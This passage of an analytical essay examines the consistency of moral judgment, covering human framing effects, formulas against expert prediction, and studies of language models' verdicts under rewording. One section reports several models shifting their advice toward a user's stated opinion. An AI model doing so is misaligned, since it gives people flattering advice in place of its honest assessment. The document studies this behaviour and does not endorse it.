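Sinnott-Armstrong used such findings in 2008 to attack moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. Whether an act is wrong does not depend on how it is described or which other act people considered first, so a judgment that depends on these things does not reliably track whether the act is wrong. Since experiments show that many moral intuitions depend on wording and order, and educated people ought to know this, nobody should trust a moral intuition without independent confirmation. But a belief that needs confirmation from other beliefs is not justified in the way intuitionists claim.

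Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 that Sinnott-Armstrong's argument also needs the premise that wording and order are likely enough to change a person's verdict. People can reasonably rely on an instrument even if something irrelevant makes it give a false reading one time in a thousand. She reexamined the experiments and estimated that on average about 80 percent of people's moral intuitions would not have changed with different wording or order, which she thought too many to support his conclusion.

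Her reply counts against the claim that framing effects make moral intuition as a whole untrustworthy, but 80 percent is the share of intuitions that stay the same across wordings, not the share that are correct. If one verdict in five would flip between two wordings, at least 10 percent of all verdicts are wrong, and the share could be much higher. An intuitionist might accept an error rate of 10 percent if there were no other errors.

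A more serious difficulty is that most framing experiments show each version to a different group of people. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong 2021) argues that this design alone cannot show how large the effects are. Suppose 60 percent of one group call an act wrong under one wording and 40 percent of another group call it wrong under a second wording. The change in wording might alter the verdicts of only 20 percent of people, all in the same direction, or of everyone, with 60 percent moving one way and 40 percent the other. The difference between the groups gives only the minimum share of people who would change their verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four kinds of framing effect by giving both versions to the same people, and the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

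*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that how worrying it is that some moral judgments are unstable depends on what "some" means. Psychologists use trolley problems in experiments because people are torn about them. Almost nobody wavered about the easy kidney cases, and an intuitionist can say that moral knowledge rests on judgments of that sort. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that we then need to find out which intuitions are steady, and that doing so is itself a kind of confirmation. Intuitionists may accept this for hard cases but insist that nobody needs an experiment to know that torturing a child for fun is wrong.

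### A baseline for machines

When people answer the same hard moral question again within a week or two, the evidence suggests that they change sides about 14 to 20 percent of the time. For easy cases the figure is around 1 percent. Neither figure can serve as the human rate for comparison with a language model that changes its verdict in 10 percent of cases after a harmless rewording, because the human rate depends so much on the mix of cases. If half the cases in a test were easy and half were as hard as the contested kidney choices, people would change their answers about 10 percent of the time, and the test's designers could halve or double that figure by choosing different cases.

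The figure also depends on what counts as a change. In the sacrificial dilemmas, it was 49 percent when any movement on the seven-point scale counted and 14 percent when only a change of side counted. If a model answers only "wrong" or "permissible", only changes of side can be counted.

Human experiments also rarely use the same design as tests of models. A tester can give one model both wordings and count the changes, whereas human framing experiments usually compare two groups and yield only a minimum for the share of people who would change their answers. People given both wordings may remember their first answer and repeat it, which a model starting a fresh conversation cannot do. If researchers wait long enough for people to forget, some will change their answers for reasons unrelated to the wording. Given Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14 percent, a researcher who finds 20 percent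 of people changing sides between two wordings a week apart cannot attribute all of those changes to the wording. A model that samples its words at random can also change its answer when the wording stays the same, so its testers would need to repeat the original wording too.

Individuals also vary widely around the human average. In the kidney experiment, individual stability on the contested pairs ranged from 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin, to 100 percent. Someone choosing between a model and a particular adviser would want to know where that adviser falls in the range.

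## Why simple formulas often predict better than experts

People eventually learn whether some predictions came true, such as whether a released prisoner would commit another crime or a student would pass. Researchers can then check whether the more consistent of two judges is also the more accurate, which they cannot do when the question is whether an act was wrong. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used such cases to compare experts with formulas. The results are the strongest evidence for premise 4, which says that, other things equal, a judge who gives like cases different verdicts less often is more reliable.

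### Seventy years of comparisons

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula predicted the same things from the same information, such as which prisoners would stay out of jail on parole. Such a formula gives points for facts like age or earlier convictions and adds them up. The clinicians never did better than the formula. In 1966 Jack Sawyer added studies in which the clinicians also had interviews and the formula did not, and he still found no evidence in the clinicians' favour. By 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl could cite nearly 100 comparisons, and in virtually all of them the formula had equalled or beaten the experts.

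*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares formulas with clinicians across 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results and estimated that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners and reports a 13 percent advantage for formulas in its strictest set of comparisons.

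The typical advantage of formulas over experts is modest, and ties are common. Even a tie favours the formula if experts are expensive. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes hand their cases over to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

However, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of consistency. Researchers had usually fitted the formula to past outcomes, so it may have done better because it gave each fact a more suitable weight, rather than because it used the same weights in every case. To test premise 4, we need a formula whose only advantage over the expert is consistency.

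### A formula copied from the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, built formulas of this kind using ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

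For each psychologist, he calculated the 11 weights, one for each questionnaire scale, that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses at this stage, so the formula reflected only the psychologist's own habits of judgment, including any bad ones.

Of the 29 formulas, 25 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists from whom Goldberg had derived them. Fitting the formulas to the same patients does not fully explain this, because when he derived them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72 percent of the comparisons.

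Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired or distracted, and so rate the same set of scores differently at different times. This scatter has nothing to do with the patient's illness, so it can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula gives each score the clinician's usual weight for every patient, which removes the scatter.

The improvement was small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's at 0.31. A much simpler formula, which added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two, reached 0.44, because Goldberg had used the diagnoses to derive it in earlier work. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average gave slightly less, 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the scatter, so the formula had little left to remove.

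One of Goldberg's results counts against a simple reading of premise 4. Making one psychologist's ratings more consistent usually made them more accurate, but the psychologists whose ratings a formula could reproduce more closely were no more accurate than the others. The words "other things equal" matter here because the 29 psychologists also differed in how well they weighted the scales.

### The lens model

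Psychologists use an equation called the lens model to work out when a copied formula will beat the person. Its name comes from the idea that a judge sees the outcome only through a set of clues, as if through a lens. In the version that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, the judge's accuracy is

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every letter stands for a correlation:

- r is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the actual outcomes.
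- Re is how well the best possible weighted sum of the clues predicts the outcomes. The e stands for "environment".
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the clues predicts the judge's own predictions. The s stands for "subject".
- G is the correlation between these two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the clues roughly as the best formula does.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave out. It is high if the judge departs from his usual weights in the same cases, and in the same direction, as the outcomes depart from the best formula.

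The formula copied from the judge follows his usual weights exactly, so its accuracy is just G·Re.

Suppose that G is 0.8, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.6. If C is zero, the judge's departures from his usual weights are unrelated to the outcomes. He scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.34, while his formula scores 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Now suppose that C is 0.5. The second part of the equation adds 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.8, or 0.29, so the judge scores 0.62 and beats his formula, because his departures reflect real knowledge that the formula leaves out. With these figures the judge wins whenever C is above about 0.39.

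For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was only 0.08. With those values, C would have had to be about 0.13 for the psychologist to predict as well as the formula. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports that C also tended to be very low in Karelaia and Hogarth's later analysis, which combined lens studies of 259 tasks from 78 papers.

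Rs, which Yu and Kuncel call the judge's consistency, measures how closely a weighted sum can match the judge's ratings. A psychologist might call a patient psychotic whenever exactly one of two scales is high, and never otherwise. She would be perfectly consistent, but her Rs would be low because no weighted sum can reproduce her ratings. The only way to tell her from an inconsistent psychologist is to give both of them the same patients twice.

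### Random weights against trained assessors

Yu and Kuncel tested an extreme version of the idea that consistency matters, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, group discussions and tests, rated them on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and combined the ratings into an overall judgment. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did their jobs.

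The researchers replaced the overall judgment with a weighted sum, with weights chosen at random between 0 and 0.5. In one version they used the same random weights for every candidate, and in the other they drew new weights for each one. They repeated each version 10,000 times. The table shows the average correlations with the supervisors' ratings.

| | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, earlier group (195) | Company B, later group (421) |
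|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company A, 77 percent of the random sets of weights beat the psychologists when each set was applied to every candidate. At Company B, all 10,000 sets did so in both groups. The psychologists there did only a little better than weights that changed with each candidate.

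If the seven ratings were uncorrelated, a sum with random weights in this range would typically correlate at about 0.87 with a sum with equal weights. That figure is the average weight, 0.25, divided by the square root of the average squared weight, 0.289. Ratings of job candidates usually rise and fall together, which brings the two sums even closer. The exact weights therefore matter little as long as each quality counts in the right direction.

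Dawes reports a similar result for graduate admissions in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An equally weighted sum of applicants' measurements correlated at 0.48 with teachers' later ratings of the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgment.

Yu and Kuncel's comparison may be somewhat unfair to the psychologists. Each psychologist assessed only about 9 to 14 candidates on average, so Yu and Kuncel had to pool their judgments. If one psychologist rated everyone generously and another rated everyone harshly, the pooled correlation would be lower even if both had ranked their own candidates well. The best weights also look better than they would on new candidates, because Yu and Kuncel calculated and tested them on the same people.

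The formulas also depended on the psychologists for the seven ratings, and replaced only the last step, in which the psychologists combined what they had observed. Yu and Kuncel don't recommend replacing human judgment altogether. Among other things, they suggest averaging several experts' ratings or showing experts the weights they have been using.

### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl recognised that an expert sometimes knows something that no formula includes. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his age, job and personality. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

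But people also see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and two of its 20 mistakes involve a fact like the broken leg. An expert who overrides the formula in only those two cases gets 82 right. If she also overrides it in ten other cases, chosen no better than at random, she turns about eight right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, and ends up with about 76.

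The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied companies that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule the results. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

Economists have also compared bail judges in a large American city with the algorithm that advised them, holding the overall release rate the same. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, so some judges had useful knowledge that it lacked.

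### Bail, where half the evidence is missing

Bail decisions are useful for comparing judges with machines because the judge's task is largely to predict. Under New York law, judges had to consider whether the defendant would return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases to predict this from defendants' records.

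However, nobody can find out whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned to court. Suppose judges jail young men who seem agitated in court, and the agitated ones really are more likely to flee. The young men who are released are then the calm ones, and most of them return. An algorithm that has only their ages and records will wrongly infer that young men in general are safe to release. Its predictions will look accurate because they can be checked only against the defendants who were released.

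To compare an algorithm with judges, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release many more people than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge 80 of another 100. If chance determines which judge hears a case, the two groups should be similar. The researchers can then let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are known. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge did.

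This method can test the algorithm only when it would jail someone a judge released. When it would free someone a judge jailed, the researchers have to assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Their largest estimates, which rely on that assumption, are that the algorithm could cut what they call crime, mainly missed court dates, by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 percent fewer people without increasing crime.

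Judges may care about things other than missed court dates, such as violence or racial inequality. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates could do so better than judges and still make worse decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this and reported that the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities as well.

It is less clear how much of this supports premise 4, because the algorithm had much more information about past outcomes than any judge could remember. The more relevant evidence comes from training the algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, which led the researchers to conclude that judges "respond to 'noise' as if it were signal". This resembles Goldberg's account of clinicians, whose departures from their usual weights mostly made their ratings worse.

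### Does this carry over to morality?

Decision researchers distinguish coherence, which is whether someone's judgments fit together, from correspondence, which is whether they fit the facts. Goldberg improved the psychologists' correspondence by improving only their coherence. If improving coherence also makes moral judgments more accurate, premise 4 is well supported, even though no later event shows whether a moral verdict was right.

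Goldberg intended his method for situations in which outcomes are unavailable, and used the patients' diagnoses only to test it. The lens model explains why the method can work without outcomes. If C is zero, the formula's accuracy is the judge's accuracy divided by Rs. Since Rs is less than 1 for anyone who is inconsistent, the formula does better than the judge whenever the judge does better than chance.

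Such a formula can be built from a person's moral judgments. A formula using the weights that Boerstler and colleagues estimated for a volunteer in their kidney experiment would choose the same patient whenever it was given the same case. Most volunteers would probably regard their formula's choice as closer to their own view than an answer they gave once and then abandoned.

The argument fails if the judge does worse than chance. If G is −0.8 instead of 0.8 in the example above, and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is −0.34 and the formula's is −0.56, so the formula is more reliably wrong. A formula fitted to an inquisitor's verdicts would condemn heretics even in cases where he would have let them go. In medicine, researchers can detect this problem by checking a clinician's diagnoses. Critics of the analogy can fairly ask what check would play that role in morality.

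The same difficulty affects the random weights. They worked because Yu and Kuncel knew that leadership and the other six qualities counted in a candidate's favour. People often disagree about which way a moral consideration counts. For example, some judges give a young offender a shorter sentence because he is less to blame, while others give him a longer one because young men are more likely to reoffend. A formula with the wrong sign on youth would make the same mistake about every young offender.

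Another objection is that C might be much higher in morality. Particularists doubt that any list of relevant features is complete, so they would expect a good judge to depart from any fixed set of weights when an unusual case calls for it. Goldberg's figure of 0.08 comes from people reading questionnaire scores, so it is weak evidence about people listening to a defendant. We cannot measure C for moral verdicts either, since its definition requires outcomes.

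A judge may depart from the formula because she sees something important that it leaves out. A defender of the formula can partly test this by giving her the same case again. If she did see something, she should usually see it the second time too, so a departure that disappears was probably not based on knowledge. Most of the people who changed sides on Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas did not report having thought of anything new, which suggests that much of the variation within one person does not reflect knowledge either. Retesting does not help with the larger differences between people, because a formula copied from one person adopts that person's view.

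Correlation also doesn't measure how severe a judge is. If a judge doubled every sentence, her sentences would correlate just as strongly with the right ones, and a formula copied from her would be just as harsh. Bail raises a similar issue. An algorithm can rank defendants by their risk of missing court, but someone still has to decide how many people who would have returned it is acceptable to jail to stop one who would not, and records of court appearances can't settle that.

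Morality differs less from these other fields than it seems, because several of the outcomes in this section were themselves judgments. Supervisors rated the managers, teachers rated the graduate students, and clinicians diagnosed the patients. A researcher could likewise use a careful panel's considered moral verdicts as the outcome, and test whether a formula based on one person's judgments agrees with the panel more often than that person does.

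Recent work has come close to this. Zambrano (2025) modeled French judges and Manchanda and colleagues (2026) modeled Texas magistrates. Their models resemble Goldberg's formulas, but the researchers tested how well a model could predict a judge, not whether it decided better. Oesterheld had expert grades for philosophical arguments, which are something like a panel, but he compared versions of a grader. A test closer to Goldberg's would fit a formula to one grader's marks and compare both the formula and the grader with the experts. Even if the formula agreed more closely with the experts, a critic could still say that the experts were wrong about which arguments are good.

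## Whether a language model gives the same verdict when only the wording changes

Premise 3 of the argument for the machine is that a machine could judge like cases alike more often than people do. A language model can fail at this by giving different verdicts on the same text in different runs, or by changing its verdict when someone rewords the case.

Variation between runs is usually modest. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios three times each, with and without extended reasoning before answering. In each of these ten set-ups, all three runs gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least 93 scenarios. Most of the variation comes from random sampling, which setting the temperature to zero removes.

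Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the effect of wording, and in close cases it can increase it. Suppose a model calls an act wrong 55 percent of the time under one description and 45 percent of the time under another, and otherwise calls it permissible. With random sampling, two runs on the same description disagree 49.5 percent of the time and two runs on different descriptions disagree 50.5 percent of the time, so the wording hardly matters. At temperature zero, the model always answers "wrong" to the first description and "permissible" to the second, so the slight effect of wording decides every verdict. In clearer cases, temperature zero helps. If the two figures were 90 and 70 percent, the model would answer "wrong" to both descriptions, whereas with sampling the two answers would differ about a third of the time.

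### Small edits and new narrators

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured the effect of wording in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, four models blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict. Another model then rewrote each post in 11 ways, and the four models judged the new versions. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

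The table gives the main results in percent. The second column shows how often a model's three verdicts on the same original post were not all the same. The other columns show how often a rewrite changed the model's usual verdict on the original.

| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Small edits | Change of narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
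| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 |

The small edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added a remark about something like the weather. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of these edits lies within the models' ordinary variation, since verdicts changed after 7.5 percent of edits, while three runs on the same post disagreed 8.3 percent of the time. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because three runs have three chances to produce an unusual verdict and each edited post had only one. If a model has a small chance of giving an unusual verdict, three runs will fail to agree about three times as often as one new run departs from the usual verdict. If the model is evenly split between two verdicts, the ratio falls to one and a half. Chance alone would therefore change the verdict on about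 3 to 5.5 percent of posts, so the small edits probably did change a few verdicts in every hundred. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since the sentence removed from one post about body image gave the narrator's height and weight.

The figure of 24.3 percent for a change of narration combines two rewrites. Putting the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts. Keeping the first person but replacing the forum's slang, so that the narrator asked "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question, flipped 21.3 percent. So most of the effect occurs even when the narration stays in the first person. The forum's slang may have led the models to answer as its members tend to, usually siding with the person who posted.

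### Does it matter who tells the story?

Retelling a quarrel in the third person does not change what happened in it. If like cases should get the same verdict, a model fails whenever the retelling changes its verdict.

However, a judge has only the account to go on, and some accounts are more trustworthy than others. Someone describing her own quarrel has a reason to flatter herself, while a third-person account reads like a bystander's report, which a sensible judge might believe more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their rewrites can subtly change who seems responsible, what people seem to have intended and how close they seem to one another, all of which can be morally relevant.

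Distrust of self-serving narrators cannot fully explain why the verdicts changed when the account became neutral. If the models had been discounting self-serving accounts, a neutral one should have led them to blame only the narrator less often and only the other party more often. Instead, both verdicts became rarer, and the models more often blamed everyone or no one. Nor does distrust explain the changes after the first-person rewrite, in which the same self-interested narrator told the same story without the slang. A change of narrator can be relevant in some cases, but most of these changes in verdict look like unequal treatment of like cases.

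Other rewrites added a sentence meant to sway the model, and flipped 10.8 percent of verdicts. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points when narrators reported that others thought they were in the wrong, and by 1.9 points when they insisted that they had done nothing wrong. One man had asked his anxious girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted a cup of caffeinated tea, and most of the models blamed nobody. When a rewrite replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models blamed him. Such flips are harder to call mistakes, because what other people think, or a narrator's lack of self-doubt, is at least weak evidence about the quarrel.

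The models changed their verdicts most often on posts where their answers already varied between runs of the same prompt. This fits the arithmetic above, since a small shift can reverse a verdict only if the model's answers are close to evenly split.

These results don't show that models are less consistent than people. The Polish candidates often chose different kinds of punishment for the same defendant, and a model that changes its verdict on a quarter of retold stories might still treat two applicants more alike than two human judges would. But this comparison is only suggestive, because quarrels on Reddit are very different from thefts in a Polish court.

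### The same dilemma, asked in another way

The models' verdicts also depended on the format of the prompt. The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8 percent of verdicts on a set of 100 unaltered posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that companies usually use to tell a model how to behave, changed 22.5 percent. GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models on identical runs, changed 39 percent of its verdicts when the instructions moved.

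In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the verdicts from these structured ways of asking agreed with one another 67.6 percent of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied. However, they chose the posts so that each of the four kinds of blame was equally common in GPT-4.1's first verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable. The sample therefore has a larger share of close cases than the full collection, and comparing its result with the 7.5 and 24.3 percent exaggerates the importance of the prompt.

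The researchers also gave the models the bare story with no instructions, roughly as someone might type a quarrel into a chatbot. The models then gave no verdict on 21 percent of the unaltered posts. Verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2 percent to 9.2 percent, and many answers offered sympathy and practical advice. Another model sorted these free answers into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66 percent of the time, so some of the apparent changes may be sorting errors.

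An institution can avoid most of this inconsistency by asking the model the question in the same form every time. The form it chooses might bias all its verdicts toward harshness or leniency, but two asylum applicants would at least face the same question. It has less control over the case descriptions, which applicants and their lawyers write.

### Order, length and the user's opinion

People often ask a model for advice over several messages. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 such conversations, based on 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, with four newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In each conversation, a scripted user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and then asked what to do. Another model rated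 the advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample of replies, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86 percent of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94 percent of the time.

Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed a model's advice in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in separate messages instead of together reversed it in 10 to 24 percent. On average, order made a significant difference only when the reasons came in separate messages, and then the later reason had more influence.

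Tennant and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero with a fixed random seed and, to save money, did not repeat the conversations. Some of the reversals may be chance, since temperature zero does not make commercial models perfectly repeatable, and others may be errors by the rating model. But all four models favoured the later reason, whereas chance would favour neither. The scripted user expressed no opinion about either reason, and the models had seen both before they gave their final advice. This makes it harder to defend their preference on the ground that a user who raises an objection after hearing advice probably takes it seriously.

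In other conversations the user said near the start that he thought he should, or should not, go ahead. On average this moved the advice of GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on the two-point scale, though in single cases the shift reached 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. Even the small average shifts matter for premise 3, because two people with the same dilemma could get different advice merely for stating different opinions. The models that moved most towards the user's view also wrote more sentences justifying it.

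In the same experiment, small talk about the weather and messages in capital letters did not change the models' advice, but relevant new facts did. In one case, if a model advised a guest to expose unethical practices at a resort, the guest would reply that he had no internet connection and was leaving in two hours. On everyday dilemmas, such facts moved the advice by as much as 0.66 points in the expected direction. Ignoring them would have raised a model's score for steadiness but made its advice worse.

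### A model's stance and its pull towards "no"

Some of a model's sensitivity to wording comes from how the answer options are presented and has little to do with the case. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier experiment in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the models' choices often reversed. The earlier researcher had also put some kinds of people under one label more often than the other, so a model that tended to pick that label could appear to have a moral preference. The models tested are now old, but newer ones have the same problem.

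Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, devised a way to separate a model's view of a case from its habits in answering. The method uses pairs of questions that pose the same decision in opposite forms. Suppose the case is whether to throw one passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat to save the rest. A model might answer "yes" to "Do you approve of this?" in 40 percent of runs and to "Do you oppose this?" in 20 percent (invented figures). Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model mostly opposes the sacrifice, while someone who asked only the second would conclude that it mostly favours it.

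Write p₊ for the probability that the model endorses the sacrifice when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ for the probability that it does so when endorsing it takes a "no". Here p₊ is 0.4, and p₋ is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Huang then calculates

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.2

b = p₊ − p₋ = −0.4

z measures the model's stance on the sacrifice, from −1 for always against to 1 for always in favour. A value of 0.2 means that the model endorses the sacrifice 60 percent of the time, averaged over the two questions. b measures the model's bias towards answering "yes" or "no" whichever way the question is worded, and −0.4 is a bias towards "no". This bias lowers p₊ and raises p₋, so it largely cancels out when they are added. A model without it would endorse the sacrifice equally often under both questions, and b would be zero.

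Huang describes how stance and pull combine with the formula

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where θ is the stance, m is the strength of the pull, s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its stance changes, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If θ is zero, p₊ and p₋ add up to exactly 1, so z is zero however strong the pull. If θ is positive, z is positive too. Averaging the two questions therefore gets the direction of the stance right even when each answer on its own is misleading. If θ is much larger than m, both probabilities are close to 1 and the pull has almost no effect. This is why a pull can reverse verdicts in close cases while leaving easy ones alone.

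The pull towards "no" in the example might come from the word itself or from its position. To find out, Huang also listed the options as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Suppose b is then −0.2 instead of −0.4. The average, −0.3, is the pull of the word "no". Half the difference, −0.1, is the pull towards whichever option comes last.

The model may also tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, whether it answers with a word or a letter. Huang tested for this by having models answer "A" or "B" and varying which letter meant "yes".

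Huang ran 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models, most of them at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 23 set-ups. At least 20 of the 23 showed a clear bias of some kind. The largest was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, where b, the measure of bias, averaged −0.91. The model answered "no" almost every time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to its position. However, only 43 percent of the planned comparisons for this model had complete sets of usable answers.

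Measurements of a model's sensitivity to wording also depend on how the test is worded. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, looked almost free of bias when it answered yes or no, with a b of −0.08, but it had a pull of 0.42 towards agreeing when it answered with letters. When Huang reversed the question by rewriting the whole sentence instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the pull towards agreeing fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which could be chance.

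The newest models were not the least affected by wording. Claude Opus 5 showed only small wording effects with maximum reasoning, but it showed several without reasoning.

### A fairly stable stance underneath

Huang also measured each model's stance without yes-or-no answers, by asking it to rate how acceptable each of the two courses was. The question had 24 versions, which differed in the scale, the wording and whether high numbers meant good or bad. Subtracting one course's rating from the other's gives a stance between −1 and 1. A model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across the versions, while its stances on different dilemmas ranged over at least 1.35 of a possible 2 points. Each model therefore found mostly the same sacrifices acceptable whichever version it was given.

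The models also stated a decision in their own words, and another model classified which course they had chosen. About 97.5 percent of these answers took a clear side. Two classifying models from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers and never gave the same answer opposite classifications. For the typical set-up, the stance from free answers correlated at 0.87 with the stance from ratings, and equally well with z.

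These models seem to have fairly stable views on the dilemmas, though a single yes-or-no question can hide them. Huang changed only the question, so the results do not show that a model's stance would stay the same if the story were retold. The dilemmas are also well known and may have appeared in the models' training data. A stable stance is not necessarily a good one either. Gemini 3 Flash rated several sacrifices as acceptable that the other models rejected, however the question was asked.

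### Ten paraphrases and nine pairs of answers

Madur obtained a more favourable result when, as part of the same experiment, five models judged ten scenarios, each in two paraphrases. The models gave both paraphrases the same verdict in 48 of 50 comparisons without extended reasoning and in 46 of 50 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 were each consistent on all ten pairs without reasoning and on nine with it.

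With only ten pairs, a model that gave different verdicts on a quarter of all paraphrases would still pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. Madur also wrote the scenarios alone, without outside checks, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict, which leaves less room for change than the five verdicts van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed. Only 58 percent of the flips in their study changed whether the narrator was to blame, so with a verdict of guilty or not, their overall flip rate of 12.4 percent would have been about 7 percent, close to Madur's 4 to 8 percent.

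So Madur's result is compatible with theirs if a paraphrase counts as a small edit. It does not cover changes in the narrator or in how the question is asked, because every model received the same prompt.

Madur tested three versions of each of ten other scenarios, varying personal details such as someone's race, religion or criminal record. Without reasoning, each model changed its verdict between versions in one to three scenarios. With reasoning, each did so in only one. Some of these changes may be justified, because a criminal record can be relevant to a verdict in a way that race should not be.

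The contradictions that Nokhiz and colleagues found in three small open models seem to point the other way. Their highest contradiction rate, 78 percent, is seven of nine pairs of answers in a single scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Across all four scenarios, the rate was 25 percent for questions about duty and about a fifth for questions about consequences.

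In the dementia scenario, one question said that lying breaks the duty to tell the truth and asked whether "this" was morally correct. Another said that telling the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and asked the same thing. "This" meant lying in the first question and telling the truth in the second. The researchers' printed example of a contradiction is a pair of hedged answers. One says the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and the other says it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Most people would see these as compatible. The study gives some evidence that small models shift their emphasis when a prompt does, but only weak evidence about how often they contradict themselves.

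### Averaging and other remedies

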